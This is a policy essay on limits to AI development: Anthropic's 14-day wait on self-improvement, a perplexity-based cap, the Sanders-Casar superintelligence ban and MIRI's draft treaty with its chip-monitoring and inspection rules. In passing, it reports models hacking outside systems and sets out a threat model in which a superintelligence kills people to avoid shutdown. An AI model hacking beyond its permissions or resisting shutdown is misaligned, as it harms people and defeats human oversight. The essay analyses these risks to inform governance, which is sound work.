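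The accord does not restrict what companies can build. A company could train a model that designs its own successor and still comply fully, provided it monitored the work and an auditor examined the monitoring. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, and no new regulation backs it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters it was only "a start" and Trump's adviser David Sacks saying the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

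The public seemed to want more than this. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Just before the signing, Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded to a joint statement by heads of state by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026).

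### The 14-day wait

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei gave a specific figure for a limit for the first time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

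Restrictions on self-improving AI are hard to draft. AI has helped to build AI for years through routine tasks such as writing code that filters data, and banning all of it would be absurd. At the other extreme, a model might design its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Nobody has found an obvious boundary between the two. A wait avoids the need for one, because it restricts when a developer may use a model instead of listing which kinds of help count as self-improvement.

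Anthropic adopted a shorter version without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve future models. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period. It also delayed the start of its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

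### How much a wait would slow progress

Release dates show roughly how a 14-day or 90-day wait compares with the time between models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The gaps were 75, 111 and 73 days, an average of about 86. A 14-day wait would take up 16% of the average gap. A 90-day wait would be slightly longer than the average gap, so the company would usually be doing its research with a model at least one generation old. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, and at that pace even a 14-day wait would take up nearly half the time between models.

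But a wait that fills 16% of the gap slows research by less than 16%, because the researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them 20% faster. During the 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken 14 ÷ 1.2 = 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose about 2.3 days per generation. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. The wait delays research most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when self-improvement is most worrying.

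Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has modelled how these losses add up. The table gives his median estimates, which have wide uncertainty, from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026).

| Length of wait | Share of an 86-day gap | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
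| 60 to 90 days | 70% to 104% | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Lifland expects the postponed training run to have a much smaller effect, two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly understates that figure.

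The pledge may slow Anthropic even less, because the 14 days start when training ends and a careful developer would spend some of that time testing the model anyway. If Anthropic would have waited ten days before using a new model in its research, the pledge adds only four. Only someone inside the company could know how long it would have waited without the pledge.

### Limits measured by perplexity

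OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and each would in effect be a conditional moratorium, because a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing it.

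Such a scheme needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Testers calculate it by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, then dividing 1 by that mean. If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

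A rule based on perplexity would have practical advantages. Perplexity is a single number that engineers can track during pre-training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit instead of building a forbidden model and then testing it.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Under a perplexity limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and the models would keep improving. Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game, since a developer could get a worse score by training on less of the kind of text that the testers use, while keeping the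 abilities it cares about.

These objections look right, and they apply to other simple measures too. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a compute threshold set at that level would have missed them. Anthropic's legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses a threshold of 10²⁵. A perplexity limit could still be useful as one of several triggers for a closer look at a model.

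### Too little, too much, or the wrong people

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compared the September essay to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he concludes that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 6 × 14 = 84 days of delay. He assumes that no progress happens during the wait, which makes the pledge look more effective than it is. Lifland's estimates, which allow for that progress, are lower.

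Häggström objects on moral grounds that Amodei recommends a delay of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt it alone. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally. Amodei holds that pausing development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is another promise to stop in which Anthropic alone judges whether the condition is met. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown and an international deal, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to get that deal.

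A wider group had attacked Anthropic twelve days before the pledge, on the eve of its stock market listing. *The MisAnthropic Statement* alleges that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised the statement. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. The record of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports the charge about weakened pledges. The signatories do not all want the same remedy. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants superintelligence research halted, and Guillaume Verdon, best known for campaigning to speed AI up.

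Those two can agree with the statement's complaint that Anthropic has lobbied for "self-serving regulation", and Sacks, at the White House, has voiced a similar suspicion. In September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit them and burden their rivals. Anthropic has since done a little of what he asked. Its proposed law would also spare smaller rivals, since it covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. Still, any rule that slows all companies equally tends to keep the leader ahead, and by Karpf's account Anthropic was winning.

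Sacks also argues that a slowdown lets China catch up. Amodei partly agrees, and says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If American companies are six months ahead, a four-week delay would use up about 15% of that lead. The delay of 3.5 to 5 months that Lifland expects from a 90-day wait would use up between 58% and 83%, or somewhat less if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models and slow down too. A 14-day wait is therefore unlikely to help China much, but a 90-day wait might, unless Chinese companies accepted a similar limit. Amodei ranks a shared speed limit among the hardest things to negotiate.

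In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the person proposing the limit more than to its length. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he doubts that a company can restrain itself when its moral concerns and financial interests conflict. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. OpenAI, by contrast, put off its own until at least 2027, citing safety work.

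The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports Karpf. Yet he and Amodei are closer on the remedy than Karpf's title suggests, because Amodei calls for legislation and a government power to block dangerous models in his November essay. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. The remaining disagreement is about what a company should do in the months or years before Congress acts.

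### Why rivals cannot simply agree

The leading companies could answer Häggström by adopting a 90-day wait together, but that might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like one. Molecular biologists did not face this problem in 1974 because they were not selling competing products.

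In an antitrust case, it is not much of a defence that a company meant well or that officials went along with what it did. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1940 the court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that government officials had known about it and gone along with it. So Trump's signature on the accord would probably not protect companies that used its regular meetings to agree on a pace of development. They face less legal risk if they use the meetings to discuss testing standards.

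A company is always free to slow down on its own, so Altman was right that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to improve its own safety. Amodei was also right to call some forms of coordination "legally challenging", because he wants a limit that each company accepts only if the others do.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, shows where the legal line might fall. Under this proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses related work, other developers learn of the result and pause too, and they resume once they have met safety thresholds. One version is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure. If each company decides alone, the antitrust risk is low, but each has little confidence that the others will stop. A binding agreement would increase both that confidence and the antitrust risk.

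Congress could solve the problem by exempting safety agreements, or by requiring the wait by law, so that companies would not need an agreement. Rivals may legally lobby together for such a law. An exemption would be quicker to draft, but it would let the companies choose the terms, which Karpf and Sacks both distrust.

### Scoring the waiting period

The scores below compare Anthropic's 14-day pledge, as it stands in December 2026, with an American law that required a wait of 60 to 90 days and embedded evaluators.

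| Condition | Anthropic's 14-day pledge | American law, 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable line | 1 | 1 |
| Little to gain by crossing it | 1 | 0 |
| Few able actors | 2 | 2 |
| A body with a hold over them | 0 | 1 |
| Breaches that come to light | 1 | 2 |
| A lawful route for related work | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

Both versions get only 1 for a checkable line because, although a 14-day wait is easy to check, whether a use is allowed depends largely on its purpose. During the wait, a new model can be used for safety research but not for capabilities research, and a better way to find faults in a model is often useful for both. The law gets 0 for gain because a company that cheated for three months could pull well ahead of its rivals, whereas cheating for two weeks is less tempting. Nobody can force Anthropic to comply, since its evaluators can only report. An American law would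 bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so it gets 1. Both versions get 2 for the lawful route because researchers can keep using older models.

These totals fall just either side of the very narrow divide between the biology restrictions people kept and the rest, but the individual scores are more informative. Nothing holds Anthropic to the pledge, and the wait it requires is short and easy to bear, so the pledge is more likely to erode than to be worth evading. Anthropic can end its experiment with a blog post, as it ended its hard stop, and will have the most reason to do so if a competitor pulls ahead.

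The law would give companies more reason to look for gaps in its wording. The most likely gap is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", since a developer could release a series of small improvements and claim that none was significant. A drafter could close that gap by barring any model from capabilities research until a fixed number of days after its training ended, however small the improvement. The rule would also have to cover partly trained versions, which engineers can use before the waiting period starts. It would delay some trivial updates, but an evaluator could check a model's age from the training records without having to judge how capable it was.

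## Bans by law or treaty: superintelligence

Besides requiring waiting periods for new models, legislators can ban a kind of AI system altogether. The European Union has banned several kinds, none of them defined by how capable the system is.

### What European law already prohibits

The EU's AI Act has prohibited a short list of practices since February 2025. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, or one that predicts from someone's personality alone whether they will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

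In December 2026, the AI Act's list of prohibitions grew to include apps that use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added it through an amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

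These bans apply when someone puts a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, so a company that trains an image model able to undress people doesn't break the Act until it offers the model to someone or uses it. The ban still has a good chance of working, because victims and app stores can see the product.

For the most capable models, the Act imposes duties instead of a ban. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce the risks. An American bill uses the same number as the threshold for which projects would have to stop.

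### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also require the United States to seek international agreements to stop anyone building superintelligence elsewhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

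According to Stan's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A developer of advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

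The condition for ending the pause gives the president a lot of control over its length. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue lenient rules, while one who liked it could leave a few posts empty for years.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

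The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some employees of AI companies support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement. He thought some Republicans might support it.

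### Two definitions of superintelligence

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and the first definition has already changed. In the sponsors' summary of 3 September, it covered any system that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the version introduced three weeks later as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that equalled people at many tasks but surpassed them at few would be illegal under the earlier wording but legal under the later one.

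Neither wording specifies which humans to compare the model with. Suppose a court tested a model in ten fields and found that it beat the average adult in nine, the average professional in six and the best specialist in two. The model would be superintelligent compared with the average adult or professional, but far from superintelligent compared with the best specialists.

The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from weaker evidence, and a court would have to decide how strong that evidence must be to send someone to prison.

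### Whether today's models already qualify

A prosecutor arguing that the first definition has been met could cite several results from late 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from a medical journal, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled half of one of the most famous open problems in mathematical physics, and five outside experts accepted it the next month. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI research problems to Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts. The model used computing power for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem.

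The defence could call witnesses from Epoch AI, a research group that tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. They tended to rely on first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two slightly older models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other 2%.

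The models do best on problems with a definite answer and worst on open-ended work, so the verdict would depend on how the court divided intellectual work into "domains". It would probably favour the prosecution if the domains were examination subjects and the defence if they were whole jobs. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals people at most intellectual tasks. Under the original "match or exceed" wording, a prosecutor could have cited that remark as evidence.

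The case might never reach the definitions, because the bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate AI research and hack. By that account, the bill would outlaw the best models now on sale.

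Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes the bill, but its argument relies on the bill's text and the sponsors' statements, and it is hard to fault. The sponsors could reply that they do want to stop today's frontier models. In that case the list of precursors would determine most of what the bill bans, and drafters should define those traits much more carefully than the word "superintelligence". The bill currently treats anything that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor, which is too broad in the same way as a rule against all research that might someday help someone make mirror bacteria.

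The ban also covers possessing and funding such a system, and it punishes recklessness as well as intent. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits could therefore be prosecuted, along with the company that made it.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published the most detailed proposal for an international ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is similar to the bill's second definition.

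The treaty limits the number of operations developers can use to train a model, rather than requiring anyone to test what the model might do. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
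| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using listed methods only |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored data centre |

The treaty's main limit on training compute is low, at 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many to train. Jared Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but that figure is a hundred times the treaty's limit, so it doesn't bring them close to compliance. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high, so inspectors would need a company's own records to apply any limit accurately.

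The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and in an emergency its director could impose a change immediately for 30 days. That would be much faster than the NIH committee was during the insulin race. But after 30 days, either government could block the change, even if the old limit had become useless.

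Article VIII restricts research, including work on better training methods and anything that would make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think this one is unavoidable.

### Why a compute limit needs a limit on research

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training an equally capable model would take about 1/36 as many operations after two years. A limit fixed at 10²⁴ operations would by then allow models that would have needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ when the treaty was signed.

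Hidden training would also become easier. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their theoretical speed perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long the same chips would take to train an equally capable model after two years of progress. It uses the sixfold estimate and the lowest and highest estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

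| Efficiency gain each year | Operations needed after two years | Time on 16 chips | Years until training needs no approval (below 10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 5 months | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²² | About 6 weeks | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | About 10 hours | 1.1 |

Governments could respond by lowering the limits at the same rate. If the limits fell sixfold a year, the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 chips to less than half a chip in two years. Inspectors would then have to watch individual computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The alternative is to slow the research. A treaty might slow it somewhat even without restricting it directly, since researchers who could not run large experiments would have trouble learning which ideas work at scale. But small teams can make large discoveries.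 Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress.

### How anyone would enforce a research ban

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Under their proposal, governments would regularly interview these people about their work, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list. A new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

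The last idea is clever because inspectors would look for the results of secret research in places they can already access. They would miss a discovery that a laboratory kept for a hidden cluster. A researcher being interviewed could describe forbidden work as something else, as some NIH applicants did after the controversy of 2003. Research to improve a general model may differ from research to improve a medical one only in the project's title. Scher and colleagues want to permit narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so officials would often have to judge what a piece of research was for.

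A bigger problem, according to Barnett, is that interviews can restrain human researchers but would be much less useful if AI systems did the research. A company with such a system would need only chips and electricity to continue the research, and few people would know enough to report it.

### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

Chips are easier to find than ideas, and large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Under the treaty, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power use and intelligence gathering, and move them into monitored buildings. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones.

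Barnett describes several ways this could fail. Smugglers leave no sales records, and governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to military data centres. Developers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but a hundred such clusters would need only about two weeks if they could work together without losing speed. In practice, slow connections between sites would waste much of that capacity, and a cap on each cluster's memory would make such training harder still.

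If governments did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from a rival country confirm it. That would be convincing, but it would also end the economic benefits of the models already in use. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite their deep distrust of each other. However, missiles are easier to count than training runs, and neither country's economy depended on its missiles.

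Bans work best before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and no one knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could watch a company delete its files, but they could not rule out that an employee or intruder had kept a copy.

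Barnett therefore recommends steps that would keep a ban possible without imposing one: chips that report their location and stop working if someone disables the reporting, renting computing power to small customers instead of selling them hardware, and inspectors permanently based at AI companies, as they are at nuclear plants. Barnett also helped write the treaty, so the two papers are not independent evidence that its checks would work. The recommendations are useful even to people who reject the treaty, because a government would need most of these measures to enforce a 90-day wait.

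### Washington and Beijing

Neither government that would have to lead such a treaty supports a ban. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said of the race with China that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He softened a little in early November, when, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he had no objection to guardrails that would not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

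China's government has spoken more warmly of international rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it called for AI to remain under human control, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. It did not call for a halt to the development of more capable models in either text, and it has been promoting the use of AI across the Chinese economy. A government can easily support rules in general, so this support is weak evidence about whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

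Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the week Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked only for "basic inspections and safety standards". Khanna's request seems more achievable, and the inspections would give the United States and China some experience of checking each other.

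A ban in one country would delay superintelligence for only a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If only the United States and China stopped, Scher and colleagues expected the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years.

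### The case for a ban

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that human extinction is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Developers do not write an AI system's goals line by line, and they can't read them from its weights. A system much more capable than people might pursue goals its developers never intended. It might then kill humans to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

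Scher and colleagues, who support a ban, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction from superintelligence would be unacceptable, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent far smaller and less likely disasters. They also think no company can solve the problem by stopping alone, since its competitors would continue. They want development to stop early because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

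The strength of this argument depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% could still want inspections and a tested way to halt AI development, but might not accept a halt lasting decades.

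Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three alternatives: an American government project to build superintelligence first, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under the standoff and high under the other two. These ratings are the judgements of people who already favour a halt, though they acknowledge that it is difficult to implement and not a complete strategy.

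### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback is that people would lose the benefits of more capable models, which might find treatments that current ones cannot. Those treatments would come too late for patients who died during a long halt, even a temporary one. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, but reply that people could keep using existing models and building narrow ones, and that it would probably take years to get the full benefit of what already exists. The treaty is much better than the American bill in this respect, because under the bill's precursor list companies might have to withdraw models that doctors and scientists now use.

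Others worry about the power that enforcement would give governments. Officials would track computers, question researchers and approve projects, and the American and Chinese governments would control the whole system. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a fair reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but it has little force for those who don't, because they see no comparable danger to justify the new surveillance powers. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of lasting authoritarian control under a halt as medium, no better than under light regulation.

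A state might also sign the treaty and continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Barnett thinks a government would have trouble recruiting leading researchers without anyone noticing, and large data centres are hard to hide. Both checks weaken as training becomes more efficient and AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a hidden project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

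If they do discover a project, they would respond with pressure, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and escalating to whatever else would stop it. Against a nuclear-armed state, that could mean risking a war over a data centre. The threat would be credible only if leaders thought superintelligence was at least as dangerous as the war.

### Scoring a national ban and a treaty

The scores below rate the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence as if the United States had passed it, and the MIRI treaty as if the United States and China had both joined it.

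| Condition | American ban | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable line | 0 | 1 |
| Little to gain by crossing it | 0 | 0 |
| Few able actors | 2 | 1 |
| A body with a hold over them | 1 | 1 |
| Breaches that come to light | 1 | 1 |
| A lawful route for related work | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The American ban scores 0 on having a checkable line because both definitions and the precursor list require someone to judge what a system could do. If Congress replaced them with specified tests and pass marks, the score would rise to 1. The treaty scores 1 because inspectors can count operations but would have to judge the purpose of research.

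Few organisations could come close to superintelligence, so the American ban gets 2 for able actors. Many more could cross the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ training operations. That much training would take about 560,000 hours on one H100 chip running at half speed, and would cost roughly $1.1 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford that today, but few could do it unnoticed once most chips were in monitored buildings, so the treaty gets 1.

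A ban by law and a ban by treaty both get 1 for hold, since Congress cannot bind Chinese developers and neither of the treaty's leading governments could easily force the other to comply. Both get 1 for exposure, because a large training run is hard to hide but a government project on a military site might stay secret. They also get 1 for lawful route, because developers could still legally build narrow systems but could not improve general models, the industry's main product.

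Both totals are well below 8, the lowest score of any biology restriction that people kept. The 0 for gain lowers them the most, and it is also the score that could change the most. A government that expects to control a superintelligence would gain more from breaking the ban than anyone stood to gain in biology, but one convinced that it would lose control would gain nothing and would have its own reasons to comply. So the treaty's prospects depend less on its inspection rules than on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing come to believe MIRI's account of the danger. Trump's remark at the UN suggests that he, at least, still sees superintelligence as something a country can win.
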